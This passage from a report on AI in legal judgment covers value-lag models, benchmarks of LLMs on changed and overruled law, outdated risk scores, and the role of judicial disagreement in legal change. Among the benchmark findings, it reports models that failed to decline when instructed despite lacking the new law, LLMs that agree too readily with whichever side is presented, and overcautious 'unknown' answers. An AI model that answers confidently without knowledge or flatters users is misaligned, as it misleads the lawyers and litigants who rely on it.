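| No AI influence (α = 0) | 0.04 | 20 |
| Default assistant | 0.08 | 40 |
| Assistant that updates faster (λ = 0.5) | 0.048 | 24 |
| Assistant that updates slowly (λ = 0.01) | 0.44 | 220 |

The default assistant doubles the lag between people's values and the best ones. Faster updating removes most of the added lag, while very slow updating makes it huge. Even then, people's values keep moving at the same speed as the best values, but far behind them.

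People in the model would hardly notice, because with the default settings the assistant's estimate of their values is only 0.02 off. They stop using an assistant when its estimate seems wrong, but by the model's formula they would still use this one 99.8 percent of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, because the person and the assistant agree with each other while both fall behind.

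The delay gets worse if institutions follow public opinion. The assistants slow changes in opinion, which slows the institutions, so the conditions to which everyone is adapting also change more slowly. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". If institutions respond to people as strongly as people respond to experience, and the other values stay at their defaults, progress runs at half its outside speed without AI influence and at a third with it.

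Some researchers suggest that an assistant could reduce its influence and update faster when its user falls behind. But it would need to know how far the user's values are from the best ones, which nobody can measure directly. The researchers concede that a real system would have to rely on indirect signs.

Tomašev and colleagues also assume in their model that adapting is good. They acknowledge that this assumption fails when society moves in a harmful direction, such as eroding human rights, and that an assistant that held people to their old values might then protect them. They chose the model's numbers to explore what could happen, and didn't estimate them from data on real people.

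The same reasoning would apply to a sentencing system that developers retrain on judges' rulings, although the model isn't about courts. In that case, α would be how far judges follow the system's advice, λ how quickly developers retrain it, and w how readily judges respond to new reasons. A system that judges follow closely would then need more frequent retraining than one they often ignore.

### How long can a fixed rule stay better than noisy judges?

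To illustrate with numbers invented for this report, consider again the three judges whose sentences had a variance of 2.67. Suppose the right sentence changes by 0.2 years annually and the judges' average always matches it. Their mean squared error then stays at 2.67, all of it due to noise.

A fixed rule replaces the judges. It starts out exactly right and has no noise, but its error grows by 0.2 years annually, so its squared error after t years is 0.04t². After about 8 years this passes the judges' squared error of 2.67, and from then on the judges are more accurate.

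If someone resets the rule to the right answer every T years, its error returns to zero each time. Its squared error averages 0.04T²/3 over each interval, which is below 2.67 if T is less than about 14 years.

| Years since the last reset | Error of the rule | Squared error in that year | Average squared error since the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 years | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 1.6 years | 2.56 | 0.85 |
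| 14 | 2.8 years | 7.84 | 2.61 |
| 20 | 4 years | 16 | 5.33 |

A 14-year interval is barely better on average, and everyone sentenced near the end of it gets a prison term that is wrong by nearly three years in the same direction.

The limits depend on how fast the right sentence changes. If it changed twice as fast, the limits would fall to about 4 and 7 years. A sudden change would be worse for the rule, because every sentence would be wrong by the full amount of the change until the next reset.

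The example assumes that judges keep up with changes in the right sentence, but real judges also fall behind. If their average sentence were always a year off the right length as a result, their mean squared error would be 3.67, and the rule could go almost 17 years between resets. The example also assumes that each reset is exactly right. If the judges' average were right but each reset missed by a year, as often too high as too low, the interval would have to be under about 11 years. Resets could easily miss by that much, because once every judge follows the rule, no one can tell from their sentences what they would have done without it.

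## Do AI systems keep up when the law changes?

Keeping an AI system up to date with the law takes two abilities. Once a legislature or court has changed the law, the system has to apply the new version. But before that, somebody has to recognize that the old law no longer makes sense. Researchers have often tested whether AI systems follow a change lawmakers have already made, but hardly ever whether they can recognize that one is due.

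Just tracking changes in the law is a large task. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) compared the laws cited in 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts with the text in force in September 2026. In 50.7 percent of the decisions, at least one cited provision had since changed or disappeared. The share was 67 percent for the Supreme Court, whose decisions in the study go back to 1935, and 23 percent for an appeal court whose decisions begin in 2016.

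The answer would change less often than that, because many amendments alter only the wording. Thai law used to divide property equally between "the man and the woman" after a divorce. Since 2025 it has referred to "each spouse", and each still gets half. But some amendments change who wins. In 2014 the Thai Supreme Court refused a woman's claim to her dead sister's old-age payment because the law did not list siblings as heirs. An amendment added siblings a year later, so a model that read today's text would wrongly give her the money. Courts often have to apply the law as it stood when the events happened, so a system needs the old versions as well as the new ones.

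### New law, old answers

An LLM's training data end on some date, so its answers can't account for later laws unless someone supplies them. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, wrote 115 questions about German laws that changed after two models' training had ended. In one, a tenant sends an email in February 2025 objecting to an eviction. The objection is valid, but before January 1, 2025, it would have needed a handwritten signature.

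Answering from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right result 40 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so 24 percent of the time. Many of the questions had only two possible answers, so random guessing would have done about as well or better. Neither model gave fully correct reasons for any answer. Unsurprisingly, both lacked information about the new law. They were instructed to decline in such cases, but Claude did so only 22 times and ChatGPT never did.

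AI systems may not keep up with a change in the law even when the new law is in their training data. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested chatbots on Indian contract law, which Parliament amended in 2018, years before the newest model tested was trained. GPT-5.2 answered all ten questions correctly in each of two categories of older doctrine, but only seven of ten in the category that covered the 2018 amendments. The paper suggests that the mass of older cases outweighed the newer statute, but three wrong answers are limited evidence.

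*LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 31 kinds of legal revision, such as widening the group of people a law covers, removing a condition or changing the sentence. No court has yet decided a case under a newly revised law, so there are no correct rulings to compare with the models' predictions. The researchers instead checked whether each prediction changed when logic required it. For example, if a robbery law no longer requires the use of a weapon, a model should now predict a conviction for an unarmed robber.

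The models were reliable when a revision to the law should not have changed the outcome and struggled when it should have. A model that ignored every revision would show the same pattern. LLMs adapted better when only the sentence had changed. All the models did worse when the change was implicit, and Han and colleagues take this as a sign that the models may be matching keywords.

### Old events, new law

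LLMs also make the opposite mistake and apply a new law to events that the old one governs. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but those statutes still govern many earlier events. A court hearing a dispute in 2023 about a loan guarantee from 2016 may have to apply the law in force in 2016. For *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half under the old law and half under the new. They gave nine models the facts and claims from samples of these cases and asked which provisions applied.

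The score is the number of provisions that the model and the court both chose, in the same version, divided by the number that either chose. If the court relied on two provisions and the model named those two and two others, the model scored 50 percent. Every model scored above 70 percent when the new code governed and below 25 percent when the old law did. Claude Opus 4.6 scored at most 3 percent on the old-law cases.

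These results understate the models' knowledge of the law. The models identified which statute a provision came from at least 88 percent of the time and correctly answered more than 80 percent of questions about when each statute applies. A reminder to consider when events happened, with no hint about the answer, raised GPT-5.4's score on old-law cases from 24 to 42 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from about 14 to nearly 50 percent. Claude's score rose only to between 10 and 13 percent.

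Jung, Yoon and Cho (2026) found the same gap between old and new rules in *CALRK-Bench*, a Korean test. They described a change in the law and asked when an offense and its trial would have to take place for a given result to follow. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 was right 5 percent of the time when the old rule governed and 60 percent when the new one did. With the most reasoning, it was right 49 and 77 percent of the time.

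These results suggest that an LLM may favor whichever version of the law is most familiar to it, rather than always the older one. After a famous reform, the most familiar version can be the new one.

### Has the court overruled this case?

Judges change the law too, and their changes can be harder to find than an amended statute. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision expressly overruled the earlier one. Five models received the full text of the later decision, typically about 17,600 words, and answered three questions. The table shows how often they were right.

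| | Which case did this decision overrule? | Did it overrule this earlier case? (always yes) | Did the earlier case overrule this one? (always no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |

A model can answer the last question by comparing the cases' dates, without reading the decision, because a case can only overrule an earlier one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shallow shortcuts like this instead of understanding the opinions.

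The middle column probably understates some models' ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the overruled case 73 percent of the time but confirmed the overruling only 42 percent of the time, mostly because it answered "unknown" in 131 cases. That looks more like excessive caution than an inability to read. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times but wrongly answered "no" 55 times, which is more dangerous because a lawyer might then rely on an overruled case.

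GPT-5 named the overruled case correctly in 82 percent of the decisions since 1954 but in only 35 percent of those before 1882, though that older group had just 17 decisions. All five models date from 2025, and current ones may do much better. The dataset leaves out precedents that the Court narrowed without expressly overruling them, so even a perfect score would show only that a model can identify the kind of change that is easiest to spot.

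### Giving the model the right text

The simplest remedy for outdated answers is retrieval. A program searches a collection of laws for provisions related to the question and adds their text to the LLM's instructions. When a law changes, someone updates the collection without having to retrain the model.

If the collection holds only current law, this fixes the tenant's case but not the sister's. Prior and colleagues therefore kept every version of each provision with the dates it was in force. Their program finds the date of the events in the question, identifies the relevant statute and discards every version not in force on that date. It then searches the remaining provisions and gives the LLM their full text.

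The table shows how often the final result was correct. The last column gives the better of two search methods.

| | From memory | Web search | Dated retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New law: ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| New law: Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 87% |
| Old law: ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Old law: Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 81% |
| Old law: DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 40% | 50% |

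Dated retrieval did best in every row, and accuracy dropped substantially without the date filter. Web search was less dependable. It did worse on questions about events before late 2014 than on later ones, probably because search engines favor recent pages.

Models can reason poorly even when they have the right legal text. With dated retrieval, the two models in the new-law rows gave fully correct reasons only about half the time. In the Thai study, 13 freely downloadable models received the exact provisions the court had used, in the right version, and none scored above 5.8 out of 10 on the Thai bar examiners' scale. When the researchers swapped in the current text, scores fell by an average of 0.25 points where lawmakers had amended a provision and 0.79 where they had repealed one. The loss came mostly from weaker reasoning, and the verdict changed less often, so checking only the verdicts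 would miss most of the loss.

Newer models do better. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also ranked 33 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, that could search the law in force at the time of each decision. The best scored 7.78.

A date filter also needs the right date, and choosing it can be a legal question. The dispute over the loan guarantee involves three dates: when somebody signed it, when the borrower stopped paying and when the lender sued. Chinese law also makes exceptions that apply the new code to older events, for example to fill a gap in the old law. A program that picks out the first date it finds can't determine which law applies.

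### Changes that no statute records

Retrieval can supply a new statute but not a change in how judges weigh a factor. An AI system could retrieve the 2024 youth amendment to the US sentencing guidelines on the day it took effect, but the text doesn't show whether judges now take two months or two years off a young defendant's sentence. If judges had become more lenient without an amendment, there would have been no new guideline text to retrieve. The system could retrieve recent rulings instead, but it would have to infer the new practice from cases that differ in many other ways.

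Models trained to predict rulings learn how judges weighed the facts in the past, so a change in the law can make their predictions less accurate. For example, a simple model predicted rulings by the European Court of Human Rights on three articles of the human rights convention. It was right 77 percent of the time when the training and test cases came from the same mix of years. When it was trained only on earlier years and tested on later ones, its average accuracy fell to between 58 and 68 percent. Guessing would have been right half the time. The lowest figure came from a test with a ten-year gap, where the model also had much less training data.

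The drop can be larger after an upheaval. Ovcharov (2026), in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, trained models on Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions from 2008 to 2013 and tested them on decisions made after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. One model's F1 score fell from 67 on cases from the period it was trained on to 47 on the later ones.

Outdated training explains only part of this fall. A copy of the same model trained on decisions from after the invasion scored just 60 on cases from that period, so those cases are harder to predict even with up-to-date training. That difficulty accounts for about 7 of the 20 points, and outdated training accounts for about 13. By the same calculation, outdated training accounts for about 18 of the 27 points a larger model lost. Most countries' courts don't go through a war and martial law, so models trained on their decisions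 should become outdated more slowly.

Retraining recovered much of the loss. When Ovcharov continued training the two general-purpose models on each later period in turn, their scores on the newest cases rose by 16.5 to 19 points, and their scores on the oldest cases did not fall. But models trained on the newest period first and the oldest last lost 12 to 14 points on the newest cases.

Some developers retrain often. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, describes JURI SAYS, a system that predicts rulings of the European Court of Human Rights and, according to its developers, learns from new decisions every month. But retraining always comes after the change. A new statute can be retrieved on its first day, but a model can't learn how judges apply it until they have decided a fair number of cases. If judges rely on the old model's advice in those cases, the new data will partly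 reflect that advice.

### Zombie predictions

A successful reform can make risk scores out of date. Bail reforms often come with help for defendants, such as text messages that remind them of court dates, and more of them show up as a result. A score built on data from before the reform doesn't reflect this, so it overstates the risk that defendants will miss court. Koepke and Robinson, in *Danger Ahead*, call the results "zombie predictions."

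Suppose 20 percent of defendants with a certain score used to miss court, and reminders cut this to 12 percent. The tool still estimates their risk at 20 percent. If the county requires money bail from anyone above 15 percent, it will keep requiring bail from these defendants even though their actual risk is now below the limit. The county's norm, the 15 percent cut-off, has not changed, but the outdated estimate makes judges stricter than the county intended.

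If reminders reduce everyone's risk by the same proportion, the score still ranks defendants correctly, and the developers can correct its estimates by multiplying each one by 0.6 (12 divided by 20). But reminders probably help people who forget their court dates more than people who are trying to flee. The ranking would then be wrong too, and the developers would have to recalculate how much each fact about a defendant should count.

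Either correction needs data on what released defendants do after the reform. In a county where judges followed the score closely, developers would have the least data on the people whose risk the score overstated, because many of them would still be in jail. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia often ignored the advice, so developers would have had more data to learn from there.

### Recognizing that a change is due

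None of these studies tests whether a model would recommend overruling a precedent or creating a new exception. One part of CALRK-Bench comes closest, but the models only had to explain changes that had already happened. Jung and colleagues gave them a summary of a Korean case and a description of how judgments on the issue had changed, and asked for the cause. The options were a shift in society's values, a new legal text, a new interpretation by the highest court, or a change in facts such as technology. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 71 percent, and GPT-5 reached 55 percent, while guessing would get 25 percent. Gemini tended to choose shifting values too often, and GPT-5 tended to choose changed facts too often.

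*AppealCase* (2025) tested 20 models on a related task, predicting whether a higher court would reverse the first judgment in a civil case. Their average F1 score was below 50. But appeal courts often reverse because the first judge got the facts or the existing law wrong, so even a model that predicted reversals well might never identify a bad law.

A proper test would need precedents that courts kept as well as ones they overruled. Otherwise a model could get a perfect score by always recommending change. Suppose courts overruled 20 of 100 challenged precedents and kept the other 80. A model that recommends overruling 15 of the 20 has identified most of the changes, but if it also recommends overruling 40 of the 80 that courts kept, only 15 of its 55 recommendations to overrule match what the courts did.

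The model also must not already know that the precedent was overruled. Any LLM that has read about *Brown v. Board of Education* can explain why *Plessy v. Ferguson* was wrong. Researchers would have to use overrulings from after the model's training or train a model only on older texts. The first approach yields few cases, because the 236 pairs that Zhang and colleagues used cover more than two centuries.

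Court decisions are also an imperfect answer key. *Plessy* stood for 58 years, and a model that recommended keeping it in 1930 would have matched the Supreme Court's position. Models would score well on a test based only on court decisions if they were as slow to change as the courts.

LawShift's method could avoid this problem because it checks whether an answer moves in the right direction, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. For example, researchers could test a model on the rule that breaking into a garage counts as burglary of a home. If they add evidence that the reason for the rule has disappeared, the model should become more likely to recommend overruling it. Evidence that people have long relied on the rule should make it less likely to do so, and irrelevant material of the same length should have no effect. Each test should include arguments from both sides, since some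 LLMs agree too readily with whichever side is presented.

To test how the model handles exceptions, the researchers could compare its responses to a case in which applying the rule would defeat the rule's purpose and a case in which the defendant is merely likable. The model should propose an exception only in the first case.

The test would also have to distinguish recommending a change from making one. A trial judge must apply a binding precedent even if it is bad, so a good system for trial courts would apply the garage rule and point out that it has become doubtful. A test that scored only the verdict would score a system that flagged the problem the same as one that didn't.

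## Does moral and legal change need disagreement among decision-makers?

Courts often discover that a rule has gone wrong because some judges start deciding differently from the rest. A system that made every judge agree might remove that warning. Daniel Kahneman made a related point in Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (2018). He said noise is useful when a selection process acts on it, because evolution works on random variation, but "when there is no selection, noise is just a cost."

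The book he later wrote with Sibony and Sunstein considers a related objection, listed in SuperSummary's study guide, that noise can help societies embrace new values. A view that few people hold can enter the courts through one unusual judge and spread from there. The book answers that guidelines can change as values do, and that an overly rigid method of reducing noise should be replaced with a better one. That answer is fair but incomplete, because somebody first has to notice that a guideline needs changing, and disagreement among judges may be how people notice.

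### Why bad rules might reach court more often

In 1977, Paul Rubin and George Priest each described a selection process that could improve precedents even if judges weren't trying to. *Judge-Made Law and the Common Law Process* (Depoorter and Rubin, 2016) reviews both arguments and the objections to them. Rubin and Priest were concerned with efficiency, so by their standard a good rule keeps the total cost to everyone low.

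Rubin's argument applies to people who expect many similar disputes. Suppose a precedent will cost railroads $100,000 in future cases and benefit farmers by $60,000. A trial has an even chance of overturning it and costs each side $5,000. The railroads expect to gain $45,000 from a trial, so they won't drop the case for less. The farmers expect to lose $35,000 and won't pay more than that to settle, so the case goes to trial.

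If the precedent instead costs the railroads $60,000 and benefits the farmers by $100,000, it is efficient. The railroads would accept $25,000 to drop the case and the farmers would pay up to $55,000, so they settle. Inefficient precedents therefore come before judges more often, which gives judges more chances to overturn them. Priest argued that this happens even among people who will never be in court again, because inefficient rules make disputes more expensive and people are more likely to go to court when more is at stake.

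Miceli (2008), in *Legal Change and the Social Value of Lawsuits*, adds judges who disagree. In his model, each jurisdiction has one of two rules. Judges usually follow the local precedent but sometimes replace it with the rule they prefer, and only a rule that reaches trial can change. In the long run, as many jurisdictions switch in one direction as in the other, which gives

share of jurisdictions with the better rule = rg / (rg + 1 − g)

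Here g is the share of judges who prefer the better rule, and the worse rule goes to trial r times as often as the better one. The table shows the result for r = 3.

| Judges who prefer the better rule | Jurisdictions that end up with it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% |

When judges are evenly split, their preferences are no better than a coin flip at picking the better rule, yet three-quarters of jurisdictions end up with it. This is an example of Kahneman's exception. When all judges favor the same rule, selection makes no difference to the final result, because every change is toward that rule. A single AI system that decided every case would produce the result in the top or bottom row of the table, depending on which rule it favored.

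The strength of precedent affects only how fast the law reaches its eventual position. If judges who dislike a precedent replace it 1 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, the same change takes about ten times as long.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that bad rules go to trial more often. In Miceli's accident model, making injurers pay regardless of fault encourages them to be careful, which prevents accidents, but it also gives victims a better reason to sue, so the number of trials could rise or fall whether or not the rule is good. Rubin (1982), in *Common Law and Statute Law*, discusses how people with a large stake in a precedent may get the rule they want whether or not it is efficient. A railroad can afford to spend years on a test case, which a prisoner usually can't. An efficient rule can also be unjust, because efficiency is measured in dollars and harm to people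 with little money adds little to the total.

### A biased judge with a useful idea

Judges can also change a precedent gradually, by distinguishing it. Gennaioli and Shleifer (2006), in *The Evolution of Common Law*, model this with a dog that bites someone while off its leash. The two relevant facts are the dog's aggressiveness and how crowded the place is. Each is measured from 0 to 1, and the owner ought to be liable if the two add up to at least 1.

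The first judge hears only about the dog and makes owners liable when its aggressiveness is above 0.5. If every combination of aggressiveness and crowding is equally common, this rule gets 25 percent of cases wrong. For example, it excuses the owner of a fairly gentle dog on a packed playground. A later judge must keep the 0.5 threshold but can also consider crowding. A neutral judge would make owners of gentle dogs liable when crowding is above 0.75 and owners of fierce dogs liable when it is above 0.25. A judge who sympathizes strongly with owners might set these thresholds at 0.9 and 0.4.

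| | Owner wrongly excused | Owner wrongly liable | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rule | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| After the neutral judge | 6.25% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| After the owners' friend | 16% | 1% | 17% |

The biased judge hurts bite victims, but the new rule still produces fewer mistakes than the old one because it accounts for a fact the old one left out.

Disagreement matters in this model because changing the law takes effort. A judge has to investigate, write a longer opinion and persuade colleagues, and will do so only if they dislike the existing rule enough. With these numbers, the judge who favors owners gains 36 percent more from changing the rule than the neutral judge does, so at some levels of effort only the judge who favors owners will try to change it.

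Gennaioli and Shleifer prove that if distinguishing takes little enough effort, it improves the law on average even when judges are extremely biased, because judges who favor owners and judges who favor victims push the law in opposite directions. They call this the Cardozo theorem, after Judge Benjamin Cardozo's remark in 1921 that the "eccentricities of judges balance one another." As judges' views move further apart, however, the quality of the law first rises and then falls.

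The same model gives a reason to doubt that disagreement is necessary. If changing the rule were easy enough, the neutral judge would change it too, and would leave 12.5 percent of cases wrong instead of 17. An AI tool could make changing the rule easier by pointing out overlooked facts and drafting the argument. In the model, disagreement helps by overcoming judges' reluctance to do extra work, and there may be better ways to do that.

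Disagreement is also much less useful when judges can overrule precedents. Gennaioli and Shleifer, in *Overruling and the Instability of Law*, find that overruling leads to unstable rules that rarely become efficient, even if people choose which disputes to take to court. Fernandez and Ponzetto (2010), in *Stare Decisis*, explain why real courts may avoid this instability. A judge's opinion has to argue that the decision fits earlier cases, which is harder the more the decision changes the law, so each judge changes it only a little.

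These are all mathematical models, and the evidence from real courts is mixed. Gennaioli and Shleifer cite research showing that Supreme Court justices with extreme views vote against precedents more often than those in the center. But Lee and colleagues found that decisions broke less with the past when the Court was ideologically divided. Their citation index might miss the small changes judges make to the law by distinguishing earlier cases, though.

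### Waiting for lower courts to disagree

The US Supreme Court sometimes deliberately uses disagreement among lower courts, declining to settle a legal question until several of them have answered it. Lawyers call this practice percolation. *Percolation's Value* (Coenen and Davis, 2021) traces its history and questions its benefits.

The Supreme Court defended the practice in *United States v. Mendoza* (1984). Sergio Mendoza, a Filipino veteran of the Second World War, wanted American citizenship. The government had already lost on the same legal point in a case brought by other veterans, and the lower courts held that it couldn't argue the point again. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because it worried about "freezing the first final decision rendered on a particular legal issue." A court system that adopted one AI system's first answer everywhere would face the same problem.

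When several lower courts rule on a question, the Supreme Court gets a wider range of arguments and sees the question in more varied cases than if only one had ruled. If the lower courts adopt different rules, the Court may also be able to compare the results. Coenen and Davis think the extra arguments now add little, because outsiders already send the Court about 800 briefs a term. They accept that the other two benefits are sometimes real, but not often enough to justify a general policy of waiting for several courts to rule.

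Lower courts may also copy each other, in which case five courts that agree provide less evidence than five independent opinions would. If all five had consulted the same AI model, their agreement might provide little more evidence than one opinion.

The main objection to waiting is that it harms people whose cases are decided in the meantime. In 1983, the Supreme Court declined to consider whether prosecutors could remove Black people from a jury because of their race. Justice John Paul Stevens thought the Court would decide more wisely after other courts had considered the problem. Thurgood Marshall objected in a death penalty case that prisoners would "be put to death before their constitutional rights can be vindicated." The Court banned the practice three years later in *Batson v. Kentucky*, then held that people whose appeals had already ended generally couldn't benefit. William Rehnquist,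 who rarely agreed with Marshall, made a similar complaint in 1986, writing that it was little comfort to someone who had lost years earlier to learn that the case had been part of a percolation process.

American patent law gets little percolation because one court, the Federal Circuit, hears nearly all patent appeals. Coenen and Davis report that some scholars think patent law has become rigid and captured by interest groups as a result. Coenen and Davis propose a way to get some of the benefits of percolation with less harm. While the Supreme Court is considering a case, it could ask lower-court judges how they would answer the question. The judges could disagree without causing anyone to lose a case.

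### What harsh and lenient judges reveal about jail

Researchers have also used disagreement among judges to learn what jail does to people. They can't just compare defendants detained before trial with those released, because judges detain people they think are riskier. But when cases are assigned randomly, each judge gets a similar group of defendants, so researchers can compare the defendants of strict and lenient judges instead.

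Suppose a strict judge detains 500 of 1,000 defendants, and a lenient judge detains 400 of 1,000 similar defendants. A few years later, 390 of the strict judge's defendants have jobs, compared with 400 of the lenient judge's. The 100 extra detentions left 10 fewer people employed, so detention lowered employment by 10 percentage points among the defendants whose detention depended on the judge.

Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang used this method in 2018 and found that detention made a conviction more likely, mainly because more people pleaded guilty. Detention had no net effect on future crime. It also reduced employment, by nearly 10 percentage points according to Dobbie and Yang (2021). They note that the estimates apply to defendants about whom judges disagree. In *The US Pretrial System*, Dobbie and Yang conclude that detained defendants miss fewer court dates, but that this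 benefit is too small to justify the economic harm.

Pattern noise complicates the calculation, which assumes that the strict judge would detain everyone the lenient judge would. *Distortion of Justice* (Stevenson, 2016) studied 331,615 criminal cases handled by eight bail magistrates in Philadelphia. For shoplifting, the strictest magistrate was 30 percentage points more likely to detain a defendant than the most lenient. Stevenson's analysis therefore allowed each magistrate's severity to vary with the charge and with the defendant's record, race and gender.

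If both judges in the example followed the same system, they would detain the same number of people, leaving no difference to study. If the system had a fixed cut-off, researchers could still compare people just above and below it, because the system would treat them differently. Researchers used this method to measure the effects of risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia, but they would learn little from it about people far from the cut-off.

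Planned trials could replace most of what was lost, and they would be far more efficient. In the example, the choice of judge changed the release decision for only one defendant in ten. If a court chose at random which borderline defendants to release, that choice would determine the decision for all of them. The margin of error would be about a tenth as large for the same number of people, so the trial would need only about a hundredth as many people for the same precision. It could also stop once the answer was clear.

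However, a trial happens only if someone wants it. The Philadelphia evidence exists even though no official decided to test whether the city's bail practices did harm. Officials who would rather not know can refuse to run a trial, but they can't easily stop researchers from studying disagreement already in the records.

### Thirty-nine shillings

English juries helped change the law by refusing to apply it. From 1713, a thief who stole goods worth 40 shillings or more from a house could be hanged. Juries that didn't want a thief to hang often committed what the jurist William Blackstone called "pious perjury," declaring the goods to be worth 39 shillings whatever their real value.

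Reformers in Parliament, led at first by Samuel Romilly, argued that the death penalty protected property badly. Victims wouldn't prosecute and juries wouldn't convict, so a thief had less to fear than under a milder law that people would enforce. In 1827, Parliament raised the threshold for the death penalty to £5, and juries began to value stolen goods at £4 19 shillings. Bankers petitioned in 1830 to end the death penalty for forgery because juries were reluctant to convict, which left banks unprotected. Parliament abolished the death penalty for stealing from a house in 1832.

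An accurate valuation program would have stopped this. A silver cup worth £6 would have been recorded at £6, and the jury would have had to acquit an obviously guilty thief or send him to his death. The program would have looked like an improvement, because a noise audit would have shown large errors in the juries' valuations.

The sequence doesn't prove that the juries caused the reform. Public opinion was changing anyway, and governments were relying more on prisons and transportation to the colonies. The juries' mercy was also uneven, so some people hanged for thefts that other juries would have excused. Mercy may even have delayed reform. The historian Douglas Hay argued in 1975 that discretionary mercy helped the ruling class keep a brutal criminal code in place. If every thief who qualified for hanging had hanged, Parliament might have acted long before 1832, but many more people would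 have been executed.

### Disagreeing without deciding differently

The juries' verdicts were useful to reformers because people could see what the juries objected to. When juries repeatedly valued goods at exactly one shilling below the limit, it was hard to mistake this for carelessness. Most noise doesn't reveal an objection like this. If a judge adds six months to a sentence because of a bad mood, nobody can learn anything about the law from the extra time.

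Selection also needs a way for successful variations to spread. Precedents spread because later courts follow them. A trial judge's sentence usually binds no other judge and may come with only a short explanation for others to copy. If Judge A gives a 19-year-old robber 4 years for excellent reasons but doesn't write them down, other judges can't adopt them. By Kahneman's test, much of the noise in ordinary sentencing therefore does only harm. Departures with written reasons are different because a commission or higher court can act on them.

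A judge can also object to a rule while applying it. In *Plessy v. Ferguson*, John Marshall Harlan was the only Supreme Court justice to vote against racial segregation. His vote didn't change the result, but civil rights lawyers drew on his published dissent decades later. Legal change required someone to hold and explain a different view, but it didn't require courts to decide similar passengers' cases differently.

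This distinction weakens the case for tolerating noise but not the case for protecting dissent. Suppose a new argument would persuade one judge in twenty. A lawyer who presents it to twenty independent judges has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of persuading at least one. If all twenty follow a system that gives the majority's answer, the argument never succeeds. But if judges may record objections while following the system, the persuaded judge can still bring it to a higher court.

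Written objections can't fully replace different decisions. They don't show what happens when young robbers get shorter sentences, because no young robber gets one. Judges may also stop writing objections if nobody responds. And when a rule is seriously unjust, the defendant still suffers the injustice if the judge applies the rule and objects afterward. The thief whose jury valued the stolen goods at 39 shillings, just below the threshold for hanging, would not have been saved by a written objection.

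Disagreement among judges harms defendants who are randomly assigned to harsher ones. Unlike participants in a medical trial, who usually consent, these defendants are never asked whether they want to help the law evolve, and the disparity has no set end date. Someone who serves two extra years is unlikely to benefit from any reform that follows. This is a strong reason to use planned trials and written dissent instead, wherever they can provide the same information.

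### When consistency exposes an injustice

Seeking consistency can itself cause moral change. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described how people can improve their moral views by comparing their general principles with their judgments about particular cases. When the two conflict, they revise whichever seems less secure and compare again. When the two agree, they have reached what Rawls called reflective equilibrium, though new cases or arguments can upset it.

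A 1975 Supreme Court case, *Weinberger v. Wiesenfeld*, shows the process in law. Stephen Wiesenfeld's wife, a teacher, died giving birth to their son. Social Security offered widows a benefit so that they could stay home with their children, but widowers couldn't get it. Wiesenfeld's lawyer, Ruth Bader Ginsburg, argued that the rule discriminated against fathers and against working women, whose contributions bought less protection for their families. People who thought the benefit was meant to give a bereaved child a parent's care had to explain why the parent's sex mattered. The Court found no good reason and ruled unanimously for Wiesenfeld.

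Rawls wanted people to start from their "considered judgments", which exclude any made when they were upset, frightened or likely to gain from the answer. His method therefore includes removing occasion noise, because a person whose view of a case changes with the weather has no stable judgment to compare with a principle.

Less noise also makes discrimination easier to find. Suppose judges sentence one group to half a year more, on average, than other defendants in similar cases. If sentences in such cases have a standard deviation of three years, a researcher needs about 580 defendants from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the standard deviation falls to one year, the researcher needs only about 65 from each group.

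But applying a rule evenly isn't enough, as the crack cocaine sentences showed. Ginsburg compared the rule with its purpose, whereas most consistency tools compare decisions with other decisions under the same rule. Consistency also doesn't determine how to remove an unjust exception, since Congress could have treated widows and widowers alike by paying neither.

Disagreement is useful here too. People who grew up thinking that mothers should care for children might never have noticed that the rule conflicted with their principles if a father and his lawyer hadn't pointed it out. Rawls thought people should test their views against rival conceptions of justice, which is easier when some of the people around them hold those conceptions.

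### Knowing the answer without understanding it

People who rely on an AI system for moral answers may become less able to notice when an answer is wrong. The philosopher Alison Hills gives a reason for this worry in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), although she was writing about advice from other people. In her example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat. A reliable friend tells her that it is wrong, and Eleanor believes her without further thought. If the friend is right, Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why.

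Hills treats moral understanding as a set of abilities, which include explaining in your own words why an act is wrong, reaching the right conclusion in a similar case, and recognizing when a change in the reasons changes the answer. People who trust someone's word can learn the conclusion, but they don't normally gain these abilities.

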